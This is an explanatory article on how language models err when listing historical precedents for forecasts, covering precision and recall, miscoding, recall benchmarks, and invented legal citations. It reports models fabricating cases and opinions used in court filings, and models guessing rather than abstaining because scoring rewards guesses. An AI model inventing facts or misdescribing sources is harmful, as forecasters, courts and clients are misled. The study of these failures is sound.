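# Failure modes of language models when retrieving historical base rates for forecasts

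## Base rates, reference classes and the ways a list of cases can go wrong

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting point. For example, someone who wants to know whether a regulator will block a merger can first check how often regulators have blocked similar mergers, then consider the particulars of this one. The past cases that the forecaster judges comparable form the reference class, and each of them is a precedent. Many questions have no ready-made table of precedents, so someone has to find them.

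Language models now do much of the work of finding precedents. Some rely on what they learned in training, and others search the web. The instructions for forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing and training such models, put the base rate before anything specific because this "keeps a vivid but unrepresentative story from dominating". That is sound advice, but a forecast that starts from a list of precedents inherits the list's faults, and even fairly ordinary faults can double a probability.

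### The outside view

Suppose a traveller wonders whether tomorrow's flight will arrive an hour or more late. She can study the weather, the time of day and the state of the airport. She can also look up how often flights are that late. MyNewsLA reported from a study of 2025 flights that the rate for the ten largest US airlines was one in 12, or about 8%. Starting from that rate is called taking the outside view.

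In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky called the method the "external approach". They separated what a forecaster knows about the case at hand (a new novel's author, style and plot) from what she knows about similar cases (how novels sell), and argued that people rely on the first kind of knowledge even when they have little of it. They attributed overruns partly to the way small risks combine. A building opens on time only if no delivery slips, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, and people judge that chance poorly by intuition. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the now standard term "inside view" for a forecast that starts from the plan itself, and blamed this approach for overly optimistic forecasts.

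Kahneman gives the best-known example in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. He asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox's own estimate, made minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as the others, and the book took eight more years to finish.

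Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke, and he defends the method only when the reference class is "properly chosen". Fox was also recalling teams he happened to know rather than working from a list, and nobody checked whether those teams were typical.

An error in the base rate distorts a forecast less when the details of the case predict the outcome well. Kahneman and Tversky give a rule for combining the base rate with those details. In their example, an editor guesses that a novel will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. She thinks she could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert into a rough predictability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast therefore moves 0.6 of the way from the average to her guess: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. If the average were mistakenly recorded as 6,000, the rule would give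 9,600, so 40% of the error would reach the forecast, compared with all of it if her impressions had no predictive value.

### Shares and frequencies

People use "base rate" for two quantities. Beck, in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, distinguishes how common a trait is in a group from how often an event has occurred over a period of time. The first is a share, *k* of *n* cases, and the second is a frequency, such as the number of events per year.

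The traveller can calculate both a share and a frequency. If she took 120 flights in five years and ten of them were an hour or more late, her share of late flights is one in 12 and her frequency is two a year. If her records are missing half of all her flights, late and punctual alike, they show five late flights out of 60. The share is still one in 12, but the frequency has dropped to one a year. The missing records halve both numbers in the share, so the loss cancels out. They halve only the count of late flights in the frequency, because the number of years is still five.

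Beck also cautions against treating either number as a law of nature. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having red hair. If North Korea tested an intercontinental missile in 5% of recent years (Beck's figure is hypothetical), 5% may be a decent starting estimate for next year, but a test depends on political decisions, and the true probability could be far from 5%.

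### Four errors, and how to score a list

A list of precedents can contain four kinds of error. A missed case belongs in the class but isn't on the list. An invented case is on the list but never happened or has no source. A wrongly included case is real but falls outside the class. A miscoded case is real and belongs in the class, but the list gives the wrong outcome, date or other attribute for it.

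Suppose the traveller asks a language model to go through her mailbox and list her ten late flights. The model returns eight. Six are right, one never took place, and one was her sister's. Two measures from document search describe the result. Precision is the share of returned cases that belong on the list, here 6 of 8, or 0.75. Recall is the share of all true cases that the search returned, here 6 of 10, or 0.6.

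Each is easy to push up at the expense of the other. As lecture slides from UNC, the University of North Carolina, point out, a system that returns one relevant document and stops has perfect precision and almost no recall, and a system that returns the whole collection has the reverse. The usual combined score is therefore the harmonic mean of the two, F1, which is high only when both are high:

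$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The traveller's list has an F1 of 0.67. If the model had returned only one flight, and that flight was correct, the ordinary average of precision and recall would have been 0.55, but F1 would have been only 0.18.

Wrong inclusions often come from cases that match the words of a search but not its purpose. Slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of a query about wine and heart attacks. A sentence about a speech that had "at the heart" of it "an attack" on the wine lobby, over the role of red and white wine in drunk driving, matches the query's words very well but is useless for answering it.

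Which of the four errors a mistake counts as depends on what the list is for. If the model records a forty-minute delay as an hour, that is a miscoded case in a list of all the traveller's flights but a wrongly included case in a list of late flights only. A wrong year can move a real event outside the period under study, which makes it a missed case. Epidemiologists use a coarser division. *Studies of prevalence* names two main domains of bias in measuring how common a condition is, one concerning who gets into the sample and the other how the study assesses the condition. Precision and recall cover only the first, so a list can score 1 on both and still have half its outcomes wrong.

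### Uneven omission and the share

Losing cases evenly leaves a share where it was, apart from the extra noise of a smaller sample. Losing them unevenly does not. Let $n_1$ be the number of true cases with the outcome and $n_0$ the number without it, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the recall for each group. The odds of the outcome on the list are then

$$\frac{r_1 n_1}{r_0 n_0} = \frac{r_1}{r_0}\times\frac{n_1}{n_0}$$

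so the true odds come out multiplied by $r_1/r_0$.

If regulators blocked 20 of 200 proposed mergers, the true base rate is 10%. A search might find 90% of the blocked mergers, perhaps because they made more news, but only 45% of the ones that went through. The list would then have 18 blocked mergers and 81 others, which gives a base rate of about 18%. If the search had found 45% of each group, the list would have had 9 blocked mergers out of 90, which matches the true rate of 10%.

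Overall recall would not have revealed the problem, because it is higher for the biased list, which holds 99 of the 200 cases, than for the unbiased one, which holds 90. Checking each entry against its source would not have revealed it either, since every case on the biased list is real and correctly coded.

The effect of doubling the odds depends on the starting probability. It raises a true 1% to about 2%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to 95%. For rare outcomes, which people most often want base rates for, the probability is multiplied by nearly as much as the odds.

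During an epidemic, people with severe symptoms seek care and enter the database, while people with mild infections often don't. The death rate among recorded cases is then higher than the rate among all cases. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) describe this bias in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* and list several outbreaks where analysts suspected it, including Ebola and the H1N1 influenza pandemic. All the corrections they review need outside data on how recorded cases compare with unrecorded ones.

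Invented cases can distort a share just as much. If a model adds 20 blocked mergers that never existed to the complete list of 200, the blocked share rises from 20 of 200 (10%) to 40 of 220, which is again 18%.

### Recall, precision and the count

A frequency estimate depends on the length of the list. A search with recall $R$ finds $RN$ of $N$ true events. If these make up a fraction $P$ of the results, the list has $RN/P$ entries, and the estimated frequency is $R/P$ times the true frequency.

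Say a region had 50 damaging floods in a century, and a search has the same recall and precision as the traveller's list, 0.6 and 0.75. It finds 30 of the floods and adds 10 entries that do not belong, for a list of 40. The estimated rate is therefore 0.4 floods a year, when the true rate is 0.5. If floods occur independently and at a steady rate, the estimated chance of at least one next year is 33%, when the true chance is 39%. The error is small only because the 10 false entries offset half of the 20 missed floods.

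A half-finished check can therefore make matters worse. Somebody who verifies every entry and strikes out the 10 false ones has a cleaner list of 30 floods, and a forecast for next year of 26%. (Estimating how many cases are still missing is a separate job, which needs a method of its own.)

F1 doesn't show whether a count is too high or too low. A precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.67 and a count that is 20% too low. Swapping the two values leaves F1 unchanged but makes the count 25% too high.

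When precision and recall are equal, the count is exactly right, however many errors the list contains. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example with 1,500 items, 1,000 of which belong to the class being counted. A classifier misses 170 of those and wrongly admits 170 of the others, so it reports 1,000. The paper also shows that the errors cancel only for one particular mix of items, and that the error in the count grows steadily as the mix moves away from it. If the classifier had the same error rates but only 500 of the 1,500 items belonged, it would miss 85 and wrongly admit 340, for a count of 755, about 50% too many. A search method that correctly counts a common kind of event may therefore badly overcount a rare one.

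### Miscoding

Suppose now that the list has every case and nothing else, but some outcomes are wrong. Write $\rho$ for the true share, $\alpha$ for the fraction of positive cases (those where the outcome occurred) that carry the right code, and $\beta$ for the same fraction among the negatives. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the share that an observer will see:

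$$\rho^* = \alpha\rho + (1-\beta)(1-\rho)$$

If the true rate is 5% and 90% of each group is coded correctly, the measured base rate is 14%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 had the outcome, and 45 of those are coded as positive. Of the 950 that did not, 95 are also coded as positive. The list therefore has 140 positives, about two thirds of them false, and its base rate is nearly three times the true one. For an outcome that occurs half the time, the same accuracy would leave the base rate correct because the errors in the two directions would cancel. For a rare outcome, false positives outnumber false negatives because there are far more negatives to miscode.

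Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the raw frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and proposed a correction. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, because the data on the test's false positives covered only 32 uninfected people.

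Miscoding can also be mostly in one direction. Recent precedents often have no outcome yet, and it is easy to record "has not happened so far" as "did not happen". Lipsitch and colleagues analyze this error in a growing epidemic. If deaths enter the records three weeks after cases and the epidemic doubles every two weeks, dividing deaths by cases understates the death rate by a factor of about 2.8.

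### Choosing the class

Even when the records are complete, the base rate depends on which cases are counted. The traveller's figure of one in 12 covers ten airlines. For Frontier alone, it is 11.5%, according to Moneywise, which cites US government data. She could narrow the class further, to her route or to winter evenings, and get a different answer each time.

Kahneman and Tversky saw that choosing a reference class is difficult. A forecaster predicting a novel's sales could use books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The broadest class gives the most stable statistics but may be too varied to compare with the book, while a narrow class can be too small to show the range of possible sales. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) notes that they left no rule for building a class beyond the general one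 to use similar cases.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) take up a starker example from philosophy in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 0.99, 0.1 or 0.33, depending on whether one treats him as an attendee, a scout or a Canadian. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem arise not only if probabilities are frequencies but also under the other main interpretations of probability.

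Roth and Tolbert think the reference class problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. If two models disagree about a large group of people, that group is itself a reference class, and its outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. A forecaster with a single question can't run this test.

The disagreement between reference classes can be as large as the errors above. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of course notes on forecasting, estimates the chance that Joe Biden, then in his first year as US president, would still hold the office in November 2024. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding the five presidents who left office earlier in their terms than Biden had already served leaves 49 of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for a man of 78 gave 85%. Moving from the first class to the second roughly doubles the odds, about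 the same effect as the lopsided search had on the mergers, even though these lists are complete.

The same notes describe an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance in 2016 after placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president", a definition that already contained the conclusion. The notes recommend using the simplest class available or averaging over many. Averaging protects against one eccentric choice of class, but much less against a fault that all the lists share, such as a search that missed the same little-noticed cases every time.

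## Cases and figures recalled from memory

The quickest way to get a list of precedents is to ask a language model to write one without searching. The list then depends entirely on what the model retained from its training text. Most tests of such recall use questions with a single answer, such as who directed a certain film. They provide little evidence about whether a model can name every case in a class and no others.

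In *ListQA*, Amazon researchers Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested 34 models without search on 9,045 questions. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables, and each answer is a list of three to ten items. Simple questions require only names, while complex ones also require details of each item, such as the capacity and home team of every large stadium that opened in California between 2017 and 2024. Forecasters need similar details, since a precedent is of little use without its date and outcome. The annotators chose popular subjects, mostly sports, entertainment, politics and films, so the questions are probably easier than a typical request for obscure precedents.

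### Scoring a list

A program splits the model's answer into items and pairs each with at most one item of the reference answer, choosing the set of pairs with the greatest overlap in wording. A second language model judges whether the two items in each pair mean the same thing, so "NE Patriots" would match "New England Patriots". Any unpaired item in the model's answer counts as wrong. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the number of correct items, and the model's score is its average F1 over all questions. Human graders who labeled 3,313 returned items agreed with the judging model on 93% of them.

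One question is which films won the best-feature prize at the Silwerskerm awards from 2017 to 2022. The reference answer is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model returned the same list with *Wonderlus* in place of *Kanarie*. Three of the four films it returned are correct, and it found three of the four winners, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75.

The model listed *Wonderlus* as a winner, but the film was only a nominee in 2017. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call this a hallucination, though the model wrongly included a real film rather than inventing one. Checking that each film exists would not have caught the error. The model's count of winners was still correct because it also left out one film that had won.

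### Scores with and without the source page

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 36.5%, among the models that answered without extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering). Just over half of these models scored below 20%.

Scores vary a lot between questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 34.6%, but 39% of its answers scored zero. A forecaster who asks it for a list may therefore get one that is mostly right or one with nothing right in it, and both can look equally tidy.

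With extended reasoning, the best score was 60.7%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rise from 36.5% can't all be credited to reasoning, because the two scores come from different models and Gemini 3.1 Pro can't run without reasoning. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran the same model with and without reasoning, reasoning added 3 to 9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 rose only to 37.9%, but its reasoning allowance was fairly small. These models all date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well recall more.

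Every model did worse on complex lists than on simple ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 44.5% to 24.9%, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.7% to 50.3%. Some of this gap comes from stricter marking. An item on a complex list counts only if its details are right too, so the scores combine missed cases with cases that were named but miscoded. On the California question, Claude Opus 4.6 named three of the five stadiums but left out one of the teams that the reference answer gives for the Chase Center in San Francisco. It got credit for only two stadiums and an F1 of 0.5, though all three would have been correct for someone who only wanted to count stadiums.

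Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran then gave some of the models the Wikipedia page behind each question and asked again. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%. The table gives F1 in percent for four of the models, all without extended reasoning.

| Model | Simple, from memory | Complex, from memory | Simple, with page | Complex, with page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
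| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.2 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 | 7.3 | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 28.7 |

The questions, the list format and the scoring stayed the same, so the page must account for nearly all of the rise. The larger models could evidently pick out the qualifying rows of a table, copy the details and arrange them as a list, but without the page they lacked the facts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between simple and complex questions shrank from about 21 points to 3, which suggests that complex questions were hard mainly because they required more facts. Ministral 3 3B, the smallest model in the table, is a partial exception because it still did poorly when given the page.

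How well a model recalls cases from memory is also a poor guide to how well it will extract them from a document. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, scored far below GPT-5.4 mini when working from memory but above it when given the page.

The 85% figure is a generous estimate of what a model could achieve by looking things up, because the researchers supplied the page from which the annotators had written the answer. Forecasters seldom have such a page, and finding it is a large part of their work.

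The scores from memory also need some caution. The answer key is a single Wikipedia table, so a model loses marks for naming a genuine case that the table omits. About 78% of the questions concern the United States, and scores differed by region. Scores were only one to three points lower on longer lists than on lists of three, but the longest lists have about eight items, so they give little indication of how a model would do on a class of 200 mergers. Every model did worse on questions restricted to certain years than on timeless ones, which is more directly worrying for forecasters because reference classes nearly always have a start and an end date.

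### Omissions and false entries

Missed cases lower a count and false entries raise it, so it matters which error is more common. In the human grading, neither error was much more common than the other. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 0.37, Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.39 and 0.38, and Qwen 3.5 122B, a weaker model from Alibaba, had 0.16 and 0.19. The two stronger models missed more than 60% of the true items, and more than 60% of the items they returned were wrong, although on half of the questions an item also needed correct details to count as right.

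An automatic measure in the same study, which looks for matching text, gives somewhat higher precision than recall, at 46% against 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% against 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Partial credit may explain the difference, because the measure checks each detail separately and rewards a correct opening year even when the stadium is wrong. Consistent with this, the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3 points on simple lists and 9 on complex ones. The human marks are probably more reliable.

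When precision and recall are about equal, the list is about the right length. Suppose 20 banks failed in some country and depositors lost money in four of those failures, or 20%. A model with GPT-5.4's precision and recall would list about 21 banks, of which seven or so belong. The frequency of bank failures would be nearly correct, but the share in which depositors lost money would depend mostly on the 14 banks that don't belong. If depositors lost money at half of those, the model's list would give a share of about 40%, twice the true share.

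Even the correct length may be partly due to the models' instructions to expect between three and ten items, since most of the true lists have three to five. A forecaster who asks for all bank failures since 1950 can't supply a hint like that.

In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on human genes and found a clearer imbalance. On questions with several right answers, such as naming all the proteins related to a gene, precision was almost always higher than recall. Differences in F1 between models also correlated more strongly with recall (0.96 to 0.97) than with precision (0.69 to 0.86). The models tended to give only the answers they were most confident in.

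These questions were multiple choice, however, so a model could miss a right option or pick a wrong one, but it could not add its own. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models seem to be cautious when they choose from supplied candidates and much less cautious when they have to write the list themselves.

Huang and colleagues also included questions that had no answer in the databases, so the correct choice was "no right answer". Larger and newer models were generally better at recognizing this, and most models did better with gene synonyms than with a gene's location on a chromosome.

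### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that remembers only two of four winners tends to guess the other two rather than name just the ones it remembers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this tendency partly to how models learn facts and partly to how developers grade their answers.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate the statistics of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues assume that all of this text is true and show that the model will still produce falsehoods. Their proof uses the model as a classifier. It receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and a statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, roughly,

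$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2\times\text{error rate when classifying}$$

The bound assumes that there are many more possible errors than valid answers, and that the model's probabilities are calibrated to the text, which pretraining tends to ensure. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier makes few mistakes and the bound is close to zero. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for one right one. If the date never appeared in the training text, the classifier can do little better than chance. Its error rate is then near one half, and the bound on the model's error rate when generating the date is near 1.

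A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. The estimate is the share of observations so far that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues use this method to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

Many facts about precedents, like people's birthdays, can't be inferred from similar facts. For example, nobody can work out the year a small bank failed from the years other banks failed. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that don't exist, cites several studies in which models were more likely to fabricate information about concepts that were rarer in their training text.

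Invention is still avoidable. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, and later training could teach a model to do the same. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most mark an answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while an abstention scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

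Scoring by F1 discourages guesses somewhat more, but not by much. If $c$ of $m$ returned items are correct and the reference list has $n$ items, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{m+n}$$

Adding an item raises the expected F1 whenever its probability $p$ of being right is greater than $c/(m+n)$, which is half the current F1. A model with an expected F1 of 0.36 therefore gains from any guess with more than an 18% chance of being right, and a model with no correct items gains from any guess that could be right. Most guesses at those odds are false, and the false ones would all end up in the forecaster's reference class.

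A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about an ordinary leaderboard would have a reason to reject it. When the question stated the penalty for an error, the remedy improved the score at every penalty they tested.

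The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still too rarely. With a penalty equivalent to three or nine points per error, all four had negative scores without the remedy and would have done better by always abstaining. A forecaster who tells a model to leave out doubtful cases can probably expect some improvement, but not a list free of errors.

### Smoothed figures

Some base rates, such as the share of quarters in which an economy shrank, come from a series of figures instead of a list of events. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembers such series. Newer models have long since overtaken this 2024 model, so the size of its errors is now mostly of historical interest. They noted that Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu had already measured more accurate recall, possibly because of a different model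 or prompt.

Crane and colleagues asked the model for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the replies. In early trials the model often failed to answer or gave a range, so they told it to always give a single number. The table shows the model's typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
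|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1980s | 0.12 | 0.91 | 2.36 | 5.25 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment and inflation figures almost perfectly. For GDP, it followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings, and for industrial production it missed almost all of them. The larger errors in early decades may reflect a lack of training text, but the economy was also more volatile then, and a model that smooths over swings makes larger errors when the swings are larger. For most of the series, errors also roughly doubled toward the end of the model's training data.

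Statistical agencies revise GDP figures for years, and the model mixed the first published figures with the final ones. When Crane and colleagues asked for the final figure, the answers behaved like a weighted average of the final figure (0.59) and the first published one (0.41). When they asked for the first published figure, the weights were 0.66 on that figure and 0.34 on the final one. A forecaster who wants to know how the economy looked at the time would therefore get a number that partly reflects later revisions.

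Information about later quarters may also have leaked into the model's recall of earlier ones. To test this, the researchers told the model to ignore all data for later quarters, then compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. If the model had followed the instruction, the two should have been unrelated. A simple comparison found no relation. But when the researchers controlled for current growth, past growth and the forecasters' expectations, a surprise one percentage point higher was associated with a recalled figure about 0.16 points higher for the quarter before (in data from 1990 to 2024, without 2020). They call this evidence preliminary.

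The model was similarly imprecise about dates. Crane and colleagues asked the model which monthly figures were public on each day of a 60-week period. On 20% of the days, most replies for at least one of 13 major indicators cited a figure that had not yet been released. When they changed the prompt to make the model less conservative, it gave fewer outdated answers but more premature ones.

Smoothing especially distorts counts of extreme values. If a quarter with −1% growth falls between quarters with 3% and 4%, the three average 2%, and the contraction disappears. Suppose quarterly growth is independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The economy then shrinks in 16% of quarters, or about 25 times in 40 years. If a model recalls each quarter as the average of that quarter and its two neighbors, the standard deviation drops to 1.4 points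 and only 4% of the recalled quarters are negative, or about seven in 40 years. Average growth is still 2.5%, so comparing averages would not expose the error.

Real quarters resemble their neighbors more than this, so the undercount is smaller. A recession that lasts several quarters also still shows up after averaging, which is consistent with the model's success with booms and recessions. Isolated bad quarters are the most likely to disappear, so asking such a model how often the economy shrinks outside a recession could produce an answer that is far too low.

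## Invented precedents in court filings

A language model that guesses when it lacks the information will sometimes name a case that never happened. These inventions are best documented in law, because every precedent in a court filing carries a citation that anyone can look up, and the opposing side has a reason to check it.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged these cases, the plaintiff's lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material, also lists seven misrepresentations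 of case law in the same matter.

### Questions about randomly chosen cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, first systematically measured how accurately language models answered questions about case law. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 14 kinds of question about them, without access to search. All four models are long out of date, so their error rates no longer describe current models, but the pattern of which cases they got wrong is more likely to have lasted.

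The researchers could check answers to nine of the question types against records. They had no answer key for the other five, such as a case's central holding (the legal rule it established), so they asked each of those questions twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses errors when both answers are wrong and agree, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

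Overall, the models gave false answers between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. These rates cover questions about real cases, so they don't measure how often a model invents a case when asked for precedents. The closest question was to name any earlier case that a given opinion cites, but a wrong answer could be either an invented case or a real one that the opinion doesn't cite. The table gives GPT-4's error rates on four of the questions.

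| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45 | 50 | not asked |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83 | 96 | 93 |

Getting the zero in the first row required no memory of the cases, because the question included the citation and only Supreme Court cases appear in the volumes called *U.S. Reports*. The third row matters most for base rates because it concerns the outcome. There are only two possible answers, so GPT-4 did little better than chance.

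The models did much better at confirming that a real case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes about any case, including fake ones. Asking a model whether its own precedents were real was therefore a poor check. The models also tended to accept false premises. When Dahl and colleagues asked what year a Supreme Court decision had been overruled, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time and PaLM 2 did so every time, even though the decision had never been overruled. Similarly, a forecaster who asks when a regulator last blocked a certain kind of merger may get an invented date if the regulator has never blocked one.

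Errors were rarest for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts. Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the circuits that include California, New York and Pennsylvania, and generally worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential, so a court's influence can't fully explain the differences in accuracy.

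Among Supreme Court cases, *Large Legal Fictions* measures a case's prominence by its position in the network of citations between cases. For three of the four models, errors fell sharply only for cases above about the 90th percentile of prominence. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest decisions and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

By 2024 legal publishers were selling tools that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the publisher's database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

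Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

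| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of those from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with about 45% from each of the other two. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at 350 words on average, which left more room for mistakes.

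The tools sometimes made up legal text, but many of their errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. In another answer, it presented an action by the defendant as a ruling by the court. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge. That citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that its link worked.

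Looking up a citation exposes an invented precedent, but someone has to read the case to catch a misdescribed one. Magesh and colleagues consider misdescription potentially more dangerous because it is harder to notice. If a model states the opposite of what a court held, the case is recorded in the reference class with the wrong outcome.

Even people who know about the problem can confuse checking that a case is real with checking that it is described accurately. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. The cases were real, but he had described them inaccurately, and his correction removed the quotation marks without fixing the description. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

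### Measurements and rulings from 2026

The 2024 figures describe older versions of the products, as beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* points out, so they are a poor guide to current ones. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's later product. The case shows that such errors still happen, but not how often.

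The most direct evidence of how often recent models invent legal citations comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests 33 models on Thai law and checks whether each law and section they cite exists. The best models almost never invented a citation, even from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker model, invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. About 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest named a nonexistent section of a real law. When the models had a search tool, the 13 proprietary ones had invention rates at or near zero. The high rates came from small models that rarely or never used the tool.

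Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague took the prompts from 50 widely cited findings about language models and reran them on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models hardly ever cited nonexistent works, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's account in the Russian magazine TechInsider (2026).

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study that found no consistent decline in invented citations over eight generations of ChatGPT models. In that study, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen (2026) asked 21 models to supply case citations from memory, and all scored below 7 out of 100.

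These findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and the improvement may have come later. Models can also recall statutes more easily than court opinions, because a country has far fewer statutes and legal texts mention them often. And a model can stop inventing cases without recalling any more real ones. When Chen instructed models to flag uncertainty, they fabricated somewhat less but did not give more correct citations. For a forecaster, fewer fake precedents in a new model's answers are therefore not evidence that its lists are more complete.

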